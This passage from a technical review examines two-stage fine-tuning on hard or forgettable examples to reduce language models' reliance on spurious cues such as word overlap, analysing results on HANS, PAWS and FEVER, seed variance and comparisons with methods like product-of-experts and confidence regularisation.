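| Random | 63,390 | 79.9% | 51.8% |
| Full training set | 392,703 | 84.5% | 63.1% |

(The text of the paper gives 37.9% as the MNLI accuracy for BERT's subset. This looks like a slip, since the table has that figure under HANS.)

A HANS score of 37.9% is odd because it is lower than a model would get by only reversing the overlap cue. Every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so such a model would answer "not entailed" every time and score 50%. To score lower, BERT must have learned some real distinction between entailed and non-entailed pairs and applied it backwards, much as Dharmasiri and colleagues' models did on the hardest CivilComments examples. Training on the weak models' subsets gave slightly higher HANS scores than training on random subsets of the same size, but MNLI scores were about 12 points lower.

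With a first stage, the same BERT subset raised HANS accuracy to 68.9%, probably because the first stage teaches the model the task and the hard examples then only have to correct it. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) is consistent with this. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempted answers are correct. Training only on problems that the original model got wrong matched or beat training on all the problems in five of six comparisons. One model scored 92% on grade-school maths problems after training on only the ones it had got wrong, and 85% after training on all of them. These models could already do much of the task, so they may have needed a first stage less.

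Another way to avoid a separate first stage is to keep some ordinary examples in the subset. Fazla and Hashemi select informative examples both with and without the spurious correlation. A standard model trained on the 10% of Waterbirds they selected had worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than one trained on the full set.

### The share of counterexamples in the subset

How strongly the second stage pushes against a cue depends partly on how many of the selected examples contradict it. Let m be the share of counterexamples in the full training set, r the rate at which the selection model selects counterexamples, and f the rate at which it selects all other examples. Out of n training examples, it selects mrn counterexamples and (1 − m)fn others. The share of counterexamples in the subset is then

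q = mr / (mr + (1 − m)f)

The denominator is the selection fraction.

Suppose that 5% of the training examples are counterexamples and the selection model picks out 80% of them (m = 0.05, r = 0.8). If it also selects 12% of the other examples, then

q = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.114) ≈ 0.26

The selection fraction is 15.4%, close to the bag-of-words model's on MNLI. Counterexamples are five times as common as in the full data, but the cue still points to the right label 74% of the time. If the selection model selects only 3% of the other examples, then

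q = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0285) ≈ 0.58

The cue now points to the wrong label more often than the right one. With two equally common labels, a model would do better on this subset by reversing the cue than by following it, so the second stage could teach the model to reverse the cue, which is also a crude rule.

For q to exceed one half, the selection model must select counterexamples at more than (1 − m)/m times the rate of other examples. When counterexamples make up 5% of the data, this threshold is 19. The ratio r/f is about 7 in the first calculation and about 27 in the second.

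*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a theorem for an idealised case, where the subset consists of the errors of a model that follows the cue almost perfectly. The model gets a small fraction ε of the cue-agreeing examples wrong and a fraction 1 − ε of the counterexamples. If 5% of the data are counterexamples and ε is 2%, then q, the share of counterexamples in the subset, is about 72%. If ε rises to 5%, q falls to 50%. In general, counterexamples are a majority of the subset only if ε is lower than their share of the data.

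Real selection models are less precise. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training images that a fully trained model classifies in a fragile way. On Waterbirds, where 240 of 4,795 images are counterexamples, it flagged 70.4% of the counterexamples and about 6.4% of the rest. It selected counterexamples at 11 times the rate of other images, but they made up only 36.6% of the subset (169 of 462). These figures come from a single image dataset.

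The same figures show that one half is only a rough guide when one label is more common than the other. In the full Waterbirds data, about 85% of the birds pictured on water are waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those on land. Among the flagged images, the rates are roughly 22% and 13%, so the background has lost most of its predictive value. Most of the flagged images still agree with the cue because landbirds greatly outnumber waterbirds on both backgrounds.

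The formula also implies that q cannot exceed m divided by the selection fraction, even if the selection model finds every counterexample, so larger subsets have a lower limit. The table applies this limit to the subsets used by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, assuming for illustration that 5% of each training set contradicts a given cue.

| Training set | Selection model | Selection fraction | Highest possible q |
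|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 5% | 100% |
| MNLI | BiLSTM | 12% | 42% |
| MNLI | Bag of words | 16% | 31% |
| MNLI | Seven features | 51% | 10% |
| QQP | Bag of words | 19% | 27% |
| FEVER | Bag of words | 31% | 16% |

On that assumption, counterexamples could be a majority only in BERT's subset, which produced the smallest gain on HANS. So a high q does not fully explain the gains, partly because examples do not all affect the model equally. With the usual loss function, an example pushes up the model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. Suppose that q is 0.26 and that, after the first stage, p averages 0.9 on the selected cue-agreeing examples and 0.3 on the counterexamples. The cue-agreeing examples contribute 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.074 and the counterexamples 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.182. The counterexamples then provide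 about 70% of the total push, although they are only about a quarter of the selected examples.

This would explain why padding the subset with examples that BERT finds easy does little harm. It does not explain why BERT's own forgettable examples worked less well, since BERT found all of those difficult. A plausible reason is that mislabelled examples make up a larger share of a small subset. They also have a low p, so they affect the model's weights as much as counterexamples do.

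### Experiments that vary the size

Most methods other than forgetting leave the size of the subset to the user. Fazla and Hashemi, for example, take it as given. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which selects training pairs of equally good answers to reduce reliance on spurious cues, found that the selected pairs worked better than a larger uniform sample, but it leaves open how many to use.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues varied the subset size when they ranked examples by final loss, but none of these subsets did as well as the forgettable examples. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, tested a wider range of sizes with a different first stage. They ranked MNLI examples by difficulty using the data maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues. Each model trained for two epochs on the easiest 25% and then on the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 17%, 25%, 33%, 50% or 75%. Except at the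 largest size, this left part of the dataset unused. The researchers included the easy examples because models trained only on hard or ambiguous ones did not improve.

For the larger RoBERTa, a subset of about 25% of the training data gave good accuracy on both MNLI and HANS, but adding a further 13% made the model lose its HANS accuracy. Bhargava and colleagues found no subset size that worked for the smaller BERT, even though they ranked the examples using BERT's own training. Training on ambiguous examples failed for both models. RoBERTa began to do well on HANS with 5% of the data, but lost that accuracy before reaching 60% on MNLI. The researchers suggest that MNLI may contain too little evidence against its spurious cues to find the right subset reliably.

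The failure with BERT does not contradict the success of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. The easiest quarter of MNLI probably contains even fewer counterexamples than the full data, so training on it first may strengthen the cue that the hard examples are supposed to weaken. The subset also came from the model's own training rather than from a weaker model's. But the RoBERTa result suggests that the range of good sizes can be narrow, so a developer could easily miss it.

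Sweeps like this need a random subset of each size for comparison, because changing the size also changes the amount of training. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares difficult examples with equally large random subsets at six sizes, from 1% to 75% of the data, on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Bhargava and colleagues made a similar comparison using MNLI examples selected for diversity instead of difficulty, increasing the amount of data in steps of 10%. Neither the diverse subsets nor the random ones improved BERT's accuracy on HANS.

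The clearest evidence about the mix of examples comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Its dataset covers 124 spurious cues. For example, an umbrella held by a person in sunshine can lead a model to answer that it is raining. Each cue has one real image and ten synthetic ones, all counterexamples in the sense used here.

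The researchers varied the share of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps, filling the rest with ordinary images to keep the total constant. They tested the models on cues absent from the training data. As the share rose, both models got better on counterexamples and worse on ordinary images. A related experiment gives results for several mixtures, averaged over five random splits of the data.

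| Fine-tuning data | Llama, counterexamples | Llama, ordinary images | Qwen, counterexamples | Qwen, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary images | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Real counterexamples | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic counterexamples and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Synthetic counterexamples | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |

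The counterexample columns are for real images. The mixed set combines the synthetic and ordinary sets, so it is twice the size of either.

The first gains on counterexamples come with the smallest loss on ordinary images per point gained. Training on the mixed set raised accuracy on counterexamples by about 30 points in both models and lowered it on ordinary images by 7 to 9. Dropping the ordinary images from training raised accuracy on counterexamples by only another 9 to 14 points and lowered it on ordinary images by another 7 to 8. Qwen also gained 10 points from fewer than 100 real counterexamples with no loss on ordinary images, but that figure is uncertain because each test used only about 25 real counterexamples.

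Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. With the purely synthetic set, Qwen's overall accuracy would improve only if counterexamples made up more than about a quarter of its inputs. For Llama, the threshold is about 30%. A developer who cares more about failures on unusual inputs might still accept the loss.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of not relying on a dominant correlation. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is nearly always wrong in a training set made up entirely of counterexamples. That rule would also carry over to new cues, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right. Both explanations fit the sweep. Training on the mixed set rewards that rule less, so the 30-point gain from that set is better evidence of a real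 skill than the larger gain from counterexamples alone.

How long to train is less well studied than how many examples to use. Yang and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on validation data that had the same mix as the training data. Training for longer can partly make up for using a smaller subset. A model would need about 11 epochs on BERT's MNLI subset to receive as many updates as it gets from three epochs on the bag-of-words subset, but repeating hard examples that often would also give it more chance to memorise them, including any with wrong labels.

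### Choosing the size with the shortcut test

The simplest way to choose a selection fraction is to try several and keep the one with the best score on the shortcut test. Reporting that score as the result overstates the gain, because the best of several scores is usually partly due to chance.

Chance alone can make one fraction look better than the others. In 16 ordinary fine-tuning runs by Bhargava and colleagues, their smaller BERT averaged 69% on HANS with a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose a researcher tries eight fractions, once each, and the fraction has no effect. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the eight will on average be 1.42 standard deviations, or 5.7 points, above the mean. The researcher would report about 75% and credit the method. Averaging five runs per fraction would reduce the expected inflation to about 2.5 points, which is still a third of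 the 7.6-point gain that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured.

The baseline is another source of error. In tests by Bhargava and colleagues, the same BERT model scored 54% on HANS when fine-tuned with a standard software library. Their custom training code raised the score by 15 points without changing the model's design. A researcher who tunes the second stage carefully but leaves the first stage at default settings could report a gain that better ordinary training would also have produced.

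Extra runs do not remove errors that come from the test set. PAWS has 677 test pairs, and a fraction that happens to suit those pairs will score well in every run. Choosing the fraction on half of the pairs and reporting the result on the other half would avoid this, but sampling error on the reported half would be about plus or minus five points.

Splitting the test also does nothing about the deeper problem that the choice relies on knowing the cue. The score then describes what the method can do with help that its intended users lack. (The same objection applies to tuning on validation data with group labels.)

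Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *SOI Matters*, though they tested on ordinary datasets from other sources rather than on shortcut tests. They compared six ways of choosing the second-stage data, including using the whole training set. They picked the one with the best average out-of-distribution accuracy for models trained on two tasks at once, then applied it unchanged to models trained on two data sources or two languages. The second stage lasted four epochs.

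In the two-task setting, where the researchers had made the choice, the second stage raised out-of-distribution accuracy by an average of about 0.4 points over six results. With two sources it lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, and with two languages the average change was zero. These differences are small, and the three settings differ in other ways. Vassef and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the first stage had already got all it could from two sources. But the gain appeared only where the researchers chose the method, as we would expect if much of it came from that choice.

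Even when forgetting is used to select the examples, researchers still have to choose the selection model, the lower learning rate and the number of second-stage epochs. On HANS, results with the best and worst of the four selection models that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried differ by only 1.6 points, so picking the best one afterwards could not account for most of their gain.

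## Gains on shortcut tests and losses on the original test set

In experiments by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, the second stage of training raised accuracy on all three shortcut tests. On the original test sets, accuracy fell for MNLI and QQP but mostly rose for FEVER. The table shows accuracy after the first stage ("before") and after a second stage on the bag-of-words subset ("after"). XLNet is a pretrained model from 2019 that learned by predicting the words of a text in varying orders.

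| Original test, shortcut test | Model | Original: before → after | Change | Shortcut: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | BERT, smaller | 84.4 → 83.1 | −1.3 | 62.9 → 70.5 | +7.6 |
| QQP, PAWS | BERT, smaller | 90.9 → 89.0 | −1.9 | 34.5 → 48.8 | +14.3 |
| QQP, PAWS | BERT, larger | 91.2 → 88.3 | −2.9 | 36.0 → 54.4 | +18.4 |
| QQP, PAWS | XLNet, smaller | 90.9 → 88.2 | −2.7 | 37.1 → 55.2 | +18.1 |
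| QQP, PAWS | XLNet, larger | 89.2 → 87.8 | −1.4 | 48.4 → 65.2 | +16.8 |
| FEVER, Symmetric v1 | BERT, smaller | 86.1 → 87.2 | +1.1 | 57.7 → 61.0 | +3.3 |
| FEVER, Symmetric v1 | BERT, larger | 86.9 → 86.5 | −0.4 | 59.7 → 67.8 | +8.1 |
| FEVER, Symmetric v1 | XLNet, smaller | 86.4 → 87.5 | +1.1 | 63.9 → 67.8 | +3.9 |
| FEVER, Symmetric v1 | XLNet, larger | 88.2 → 88.7 | +0.5 | 68.8 → 75.3 | +6.5 |

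The paper also reports a gain of 8.4 points on HANS, but that figure compares the best of five retrained models (71.3%) with the average ordinary model (62.9%). The gain between averages is 7.6 points. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The retrained models had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so chance would account for the extra 0.8 points. The ordinary models had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the best of five would score about 64.6%, and comparing best with best would give a gain of about 6.7 points.

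The second stage also helped larger models. It raised the larger XLNet's score on HANS from 76.1% to 83.1%, about the same gain as for the smaller BERT. The larger BERT scored 70.6% on HANS without the second stage, and the smaller one scored 70.5% with it, so size alone can help as much on that test. On PAWS, the larger BERT was only 1.5 points better than the smaller one before retraining, so the second stage helped far more than size did.

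The PAWS gains are the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Even the best score, 65.2%, is below the roughly 72% that a program would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". The smaller BERT answered "paraphrase" for nearly every PAWS pair. If it had switched a random 38% of those answers to "not a paraphrase", it would have gained the same 14.3 points without learning anything about meaning. (The gains are also specific to these three tests, because the same retraining brought no improvement on several others.)

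### How many counterexamples make the trade worthwhile

A test's overall change depends on its mix of examples. Let m be the share of counterexamples in the test, G the gain on them in points, and L the loss on all other examples. Then

change in accuracy = mG − (1 − m)L

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a second stage gains 14 points on counterexamples and loses 2 on the rest. On a test with 5% counterexamples, accuracy changes by 0.05 × 14 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.2 points. If half of the test examples are counterexamples, it changes by 7 − 1 = +6 points. The same model therefore looks worse on the first test and much better on the second. The break-even share, at which gains and losses cancel, is

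m = L / (G + L) = 2 / 16 = 12.5%

G and L can be measured on HANS because the overlap cue gives the right answer for every entailed pair in it and the wrong answer for every other pair. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) repeated the experiment with three runs per model and reported results for each half separately. They also tested the smaller RoBERTa and product-of-experts. The last column shows the break-even share calculated from their figures.

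| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, overall | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% | |
| BERT, second stage | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 73.8% | 20% |
| BERT, product-of-experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 66.9% | 45% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.2% | 98.5% | 48.2% | 73.3% | |
| RoBERTa, second stage | 85.6% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 78.9% | 33% |
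| RoBERTa, product-of-experts | 84.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% | 77.0% | 45% |

For BERT, the second stage gained 26.6 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost 6.7 on the entailed ones. Averaging the two changes gives about 10 points, which matches the overall gain. Product-of-experts did better on the non-entailed pairs but lost so much on the entailed ones that most of the benefit disappeared. Fine-tuning BERT for 20 epochs, with no second stage, lost nothing on the entailed pairs but gained only 3.3 points on the non-entailed ones.

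Based on counts by McCoy and colleagues, who built HANS, the overlap rule fails on only about 11% of the MNLI training pairs it applies to, well below the 20% needed to break even. If MNLI pairs with complete overlap behaved exactly like HANS pairs, BERT would lose about 3 points on them. They probably behave somewhat differently, since a crude rule about negation correctly labels about half of the exceptions. But a second stage would probably not raise overall accuracy for a developer whose inputs resemble MNLI, even on inputs with complete overlap.

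Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report the average of the MNLI and HANS scores, which rises from 73.7% to 76.8%. This is the accuracy of a model that gets half of its inputs from each source, so it doesn't show how the net effect depends on the mix of inputs. The second stage gains 7.6 points on HANS and loses 1.3 on MNLI, so it improves overall accuracy only if at least 15% of inputs resemble HANS. For PAWS, the threshold is 12%.

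### Where the losses on MNLI and QQP occur

An appendix to the same paper divides both original test sets by label and by whether a pair's word overlap is above or below average. The model here is the smaller BERT, retrained on the bag-of-words subset. For QQP, "positive" means paraphrase.

| Pairs | Overlap cue | MNLI: before → after | Change | QQP: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
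| Positive, high overlap | Right | 89.9 → 85.1 | −4.8 | 90.8 → 87.2 | −3.6 |
| Positive, low overlap | Wrong | 76.0 → 73.4 | −2.6 | 88.9 → 87.4 | −1.5 |
| Other, high overlap | Wrong | 85.5 → 86.9 | +1.4 | 85.6 → 86.4 | +0.8 |
| Other, low overlap | Right | 84.6 → 85.0 | +0.4 | 95.0 → 95.2 | +0.2 |

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the second stage improves performance on counterexamples. The third row fits this claim, but the second does not. Positive pairs with low overlap are also counterexamples, so a model that relied less on overlap should get more of them right. Instead, accuracy on these pairs fell on both datasets.

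Whether accuracy rose or fell depended more on a pair's label than on the cue. Accuracy fell in both positive groups and rose in the other two, as one would expect if the model had simply become less likely to answer "entailed" or "paraphrase". Only the sizes of the changes, which are larger for high-overlap pairs, show a weaker reliance on the cue. The averages imply that about 58% of MNLI's entailed pairs and a third of its other pairs have high overlap. Weighted by group size, accuracy fell by about 0.2 points on counterexamples to the cue and about 1.3 points on pairs that agree with it.

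This split is crude because slightly above-average overlap is a weak cue compared with the complete overlap in HANS, so many of these "counterexamples" would hardly have misled the first-stage model. This difference in cue strength matters for the trade-off, since G can be large on a shortcut test and close to zero on the milder counterexamples in ordinary data.

QQP's label errors may also contribute to the loss on that dataset, as Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest. Mislabeled training examples could collect among the forgettable examples, and retraining on them would teach the model wrong answers and make it worse.

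Errors in the test labels would be a better explanation for the loss, but only if they correlate with the cue. If a fraction e of the labels in a two-label test set are flipped at random, a true change in accuracy appears as (1 − 2e) times its real size. At an error rate of 5%, the measured loss of 1.9 points would correspond to a real loss of 2.1, so random errors make the loss look smaller than it is. Label errors could exaggerate the loss if annotators were also misled by word overlap. An annotator in a hurry might mark "How do I get from Paris to Lyon?" and "How do I get from Lyon to Paris?" as paraphrases. The ordinary model would make the same mistake and be scored as correct, while a better model would be scored as wrong. Relabelling the QQP test pairs on which the two models disagree would show how often this happens.

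Reducing a model's reliance on word overlap also lowers accuracy more on QQP than on MNLI. Utama and colleagues trained a small model on overlap features alone, and it classified almost 80% of QQP's training examples correctly. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all QQP examples, compared with 12% for MNLI. Every method they tried lowered QQP accuracy, mainly on paraphrases.

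### Why FEVER accuracy rose

FEVER is the exception, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note the increase without explaining it. In the formula, L was negative or close to zero, so the second stage's benefit came with little or no loss.

Unfinished training in the first stage could have this effect. The first-stage learning rate for FEVER was less than half the rate for the other two datasets, and the bag-of-words model selected 31% of the training set. A second stage on such a large subset may act partly as additional ordinary training. The random-subset control showed little benefit from extra training on MNLI, but it did not include FEVER.

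Another possible explanation is the nature of the cue. The claim's wording alone is not enough for good accuracy on FEVER, so a model has to use the evidence even on ordinary examples. Hard examples with misleading claims can push the model to use the evidence more, which would help on both tests. In QQP, the overlap cue already gives the right answer so often that there is much less to gain.

Utama and colleagues also raised FEVER accuracy, from 85.8% to 86.4%, with a method called confidence regularisation, but their product-of-experts model scored only 83.3%. Reducing reliance on the claim therefore does not always lower in-distribution accuracy on FEVER. The result also depends on the model, since the larger BERT lost 0.4 points in its second stage while both sizes of XLNet improved.

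### A shifted threshold or better discrimination

A model labels a HANS pair as entailment when the probability it assigns to entailment exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured accuracy on HANS at different thresholds. Ordinary BERT could already separate many of the entailed pairs from the others, but only at a threshold far above 0.5. After the second stage, 0.5 was the best threshold.

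Suppose a model assigns an entailment probability of 0.999 to every entailed pair in HANS and 0.97 to every non-entailed pair. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it labels every pair as entailed and scores 50%, but with a threshold of 0.99 it labels every pair correctly. The model has learned the distinction, but the cue has raised all of its probabilities above the usual threshold.

The second stage could therefore raise HANS accuracy by lowering the entailment probabilities of high-overlap pairs without changing their order, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. It could also raise accuracy by ranking entailed pairs above non-entailed ones more often, and only this change would mean that the model had become better at distinguishing them.

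The results by label show that the retrained model had good information about which "entailed" answers to change, rather than giving fewer of them indiscriminately. Rajaee and colleagues' ordinary BERT wrongly called 70.7% of the non-entailed pairs entailed, and retraining improved accuracy on those pairs by 26.6 points. Switching "entailed" answers at random would have required changing 38% of them to achieve the same gain, and accuracy on the entailed pairs would have fallen by 37 points. It actually fell by 6.7. This comparison doesn't show whether ordinary BERT already had the same information.

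A standard calculation from signal detection theory gives a rough answer. Assume that the model's scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs form two bell curves of equal width. Let H be the share of entailed pairs that the model calls entailed, F the share of non-entailed pairs that it calls entailed, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The distance between the two curves is

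d′ = z(H) − z(F)

When the two kinds of pair are equally common, the best possible accuracy is the share of a normal curve that lies below d′/2. For ordinary BERT, H is 98.5% and F is 70.7%, so d′ is 2.17 − 0.54 = 1.63 and the best possible accuracy is about 79%. For the retrained BERT, H is 91.8% and F is 44.1%, so d′ is 1.39 + 0.15 = 1.54 and the best possible accuracy is about 78%. On this calculation, the second stage did not improve discrimination, and a better threshold would have helped ordinary BERT more than the second stage did. For RoBERTa, the best possible accuracy falls from about 86% to 80%.

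These numbers are too uncertain to show that discrimination got worse. Ordinary BERT's 98.5% on entailed pairs varied by 1.2 points between runs, and small differences near 100% have large effects on z. Over that range, its best possible accuracy would be between 76% and 86%. The assumption about the curves also looks wrong for the retrained model. It implies that a higher threshold would raise that model's accuracy by several points, but Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that 0.5 was already best. If the calculation overestimates the retrained model's best accuracy, it may also overestimate ordinary BERT's.

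A single example, chosen to illustrate the method, gives a little evidence that the retrained model represents sentence pairs differently. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took one non-entailed HANS pair and looked up the training examples with the most similar representations. After retraining, one of the two closest was "He sat patiently as she talked" followed by "She sat patiently as he spoke", which also swaps who does what.

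A shifted threshold probably accounts for most of the gain on HANS, and the evidence that the retrained model better separates entailed from non-entailed pairs is weak. The shift is still useful, because setting the threshold by hand requires labelled examples like those in HANS, and therefore knowledge of the cue. A very high threshold would also do badly on ordinary entailed pairs with little word overlap, because the model gives them lower probabilities. The second stage lets one threshold work reasonably well on both tests. To measure its advantage directly, one could raise ordinary BERT's threshold until its MNLI accuracy fell by 1.3 points, then compare the two models on HANS.

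### Comparison with methods that use a known cue

Most of the earlier remedies, like product-of-experts, use a deliberately limited model, such as one given only overlap features, to reduce the influence of examples that the cue explains. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is small when the cue is enough to predict the answer. Product-of-experts combines the limited model's probabilities with the main model's during training. Learned-mixin is a variant of product-of-experts in which the main model learns how much to use the limited model on each example.

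Confidence regularisation, which Utama and colleagues introduced, keeps every example but makes the target answers less certain. An ordinary model, the teacher, first assigns a probability to each possible label for every training example. The method raises each probability to the power 1 − β, where β is the probability that the limited model gives to the correct label, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A new model then trains on these softened targets, so it learns to make less confident predictions where the cue is strong. For example, if the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and β is 0.8, the new targets are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If β is 0, the targets are the same as the teacher's probabilities.

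Ordinary BERT's scores vary between studies, so the fairest way to compare methods is by each one's change from its own baseline. All rows use the smaller BERT.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage, bag of words | −1.3 | +7.6 | −1.9 | +14.3 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.0 | +8.0 | −1.9 | +5.5 | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| Product-of-experts | −1.6 | +8.1 | −2.2 | +21.5 | −2.5 | +3.8 |
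| Learned-mixin | about 0 | +3.8 | −4.4 | +22.5 | −2.7 | +2.5 |
| Reweighting by phrases in the claim | | | | | −0.3 | +3.8 |

The last four rows come from Utama and colleagues. They report QQP and PAWS accuracy separately for each label, so the table gives an average for each dataset, weighted by the label shares that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used for the same purpose. The MNLI figure for product-of-experts comes from MNLI's hidden test set, and the other MNLI figures come from its development set.

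Confidence regularisation has the better trade-off, with a slightly larger gain on HANS and no loss on MNLI. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report a higher HANS score for their method, 70.5% against 69.1%, but their ordinary BERT also started 1.8 points higher. Their comparison includes an earlier reweighting method that scored 83.5% on MNLI and 69.2% on HANS, close to the second stage on both.

The paper also reports a clear win on PAWS over confidence regularisation, the only rival method in its table. Product-of-experts and learned-mixin both gained more, but they did so by losing many correct "paraphrase" answers. The second stage may have done the same to some extent.

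On FEVER-Symmetric, the second stage beat confidence regularisation by 0.7 points, or five of the 717 pairs. Reweighting gained slightly more than either. The second stage stands out on FEVER for its higher accuracy on the original test.

The second stage achieved these results without using a known cue to select its examples, while the other methods in the table used a limited model designed for the test they were judged on. Matching them is a good result for a method that people can use before they know what is wrong with the data.

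He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, used a method equivalent to product-of-experts and found that results depended heavily on the choice of limited model. Their HANS scores below are F1 scores for non-entailed pairs only, which combine the share of a model's "not entailed" answers that are correct with the share of non-entailed pairs that it finds.

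| Limited model | MNLI accuracy | HANS, unbroken stretch | HANS, complete clause | HANS, general overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 84.5% | 0.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 23.7 | 40.8 | 79.8 |
| Bag of words | 82.1% | 29.5 | 40.3 | 75.2 |
| Handcrafted overlap features | 81.7% | 41.2 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

The handcrafted model captured the cue best and produced the largest gains on the two narrower kinds of pair, but also the largest loss on MNLI. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compare their method only with the hypothesis-only version, whose overall HANS accuracy they give as 67.1%. Comparing it with the handcrafted version as well would have shown a larger gain together with a larger loss.

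He and colleagues give two reasons for the in-distribution losses. Training no longer optimizes accuracy on the original mix of examples, and the model learns less from examples whose labels the cue predicts, which reduces the effective amount of data. When they removed those examples, BERT's MNLI accuracy dropped to between 51.7% and 65.5%. Retraining in a second stage still optimizes for a different mix of examples, but it largely avoids the loss of data because the model has already trained on the full set.

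Utama and colleagues also tested how much of their gain depended on the cue. Training a new BERT on the teacher's unmodified probabilities raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, compared with 69.1% for the full method. So about 40% of the improvement came from a step that did not use the cue, which is another reason to treat a gain of a few points on HANS with caution.

### Variation between training runs

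HANS scores also vary widely between runs of the same method. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and on average two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of its examples.

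The models performed similarly on five of the six main HANS categories. On the sixth, which contains non-entailed pairs that test overlap in general, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Within this category, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. One model had learned nothing about who did what to whom and another had learned a fair amount, but this difference would not have been visible in their MNLI scores.

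The category makes up a sixth of HANS, so the 50-point gap between its worst and best runs would by itself change the overall score by 8.3 points. That is more than the second stage's average gain. A researcher who ran each method once could report an improvement of this size by chance.

Average scores differ between studies too, even though all of the studies below fine-tuned the same smaller BERT on MNLI.

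| Source | Ordinary BERT on HANS | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) | 54.4% | 2.6 |
| McCoy and colleagues, 100 runs | about 57% | 2 to 3 (estimated) |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1% | 1.1 |
| *Guide the Learner* (2023) | 62.9% | 2.7 |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | 62.9% | 1.5 |
| Rajaee and colleagues | 63.9% | 1.7 |

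The second row combines separate results for the six categories. The highest average is 9.5 points above the lowest. In the study with the lowest baseline, product-of-experts gained 9 points to reach 63.4%, which is slightly below what Rajaee and colleagues got from BERT with no remedy. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.

How large a gain has to be depends on the number of runs. If each of two methods has a standard deviation of s and n runs, the 95% margin on the difference between their averages is approximately

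1.96 × s × √(2/n)

With s = 2.7, the margin is 7.5 points with one run of each method and 3.3 points with five. Reducing it to one point would take about 56 runs of each method. Many comparisons of methods rest on differences of one or two points on HANS, which are weak evidence that one method is better when each has the usual five runs.

The main HANS gain of 7.6 points is well above its margin of error, which is about 1.5 points based on the standard deviations that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report. Rajaee and colleagues found a larger gain in separate runs. Retraining also cut the standard deviation on HANS by at least half in both studies, but on PAWS it increased the standard deviation from 1.5 to 5.2 points. If the PAWS averages also come from five runs, the gain of 14.3 points there has a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

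The losses on MNLI are small, but they are less likely to be chance than gains of the same size on HANS would be. MNLI scores across the 100 ordinary runs spanned only 1.2 points, so an average loss of 1.3 points is very unlikely to be chance.

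## Other ways to use the selected examples: heavier weights and last-layer retraining

Continued training on the subset alone lowered in-distribution accuracy on MNLI and QQP by one to three points. Developers might reduce this loss by keeping the easy examples in the training data and giving the hard ones more weight, or by using the selected examples to update only a small part of the model.

### Just Train Twice

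Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, kept every example and repeated the hard ones:

1. Train a selection model briefly on the full training set (two epochs for text).
2. Collect the set E of training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model, starting from the pretrained weights, on the full training set with each example in E repeated λ times per epoch.

The new model minimises

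J(θ) = λ Σ_(x,y)∈E ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ_(x,y)∉E ℓ(x, y; θ)

where ℓ is the usual loss and θ stands for the model's weights. With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, it approaches training on the errors alone, which worked badly when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried it on forgettable examples without a first stage.

If the selection model gets a share e of the examples wrong, the errors' share of the new training data is

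λe / (λe + 1 − e)

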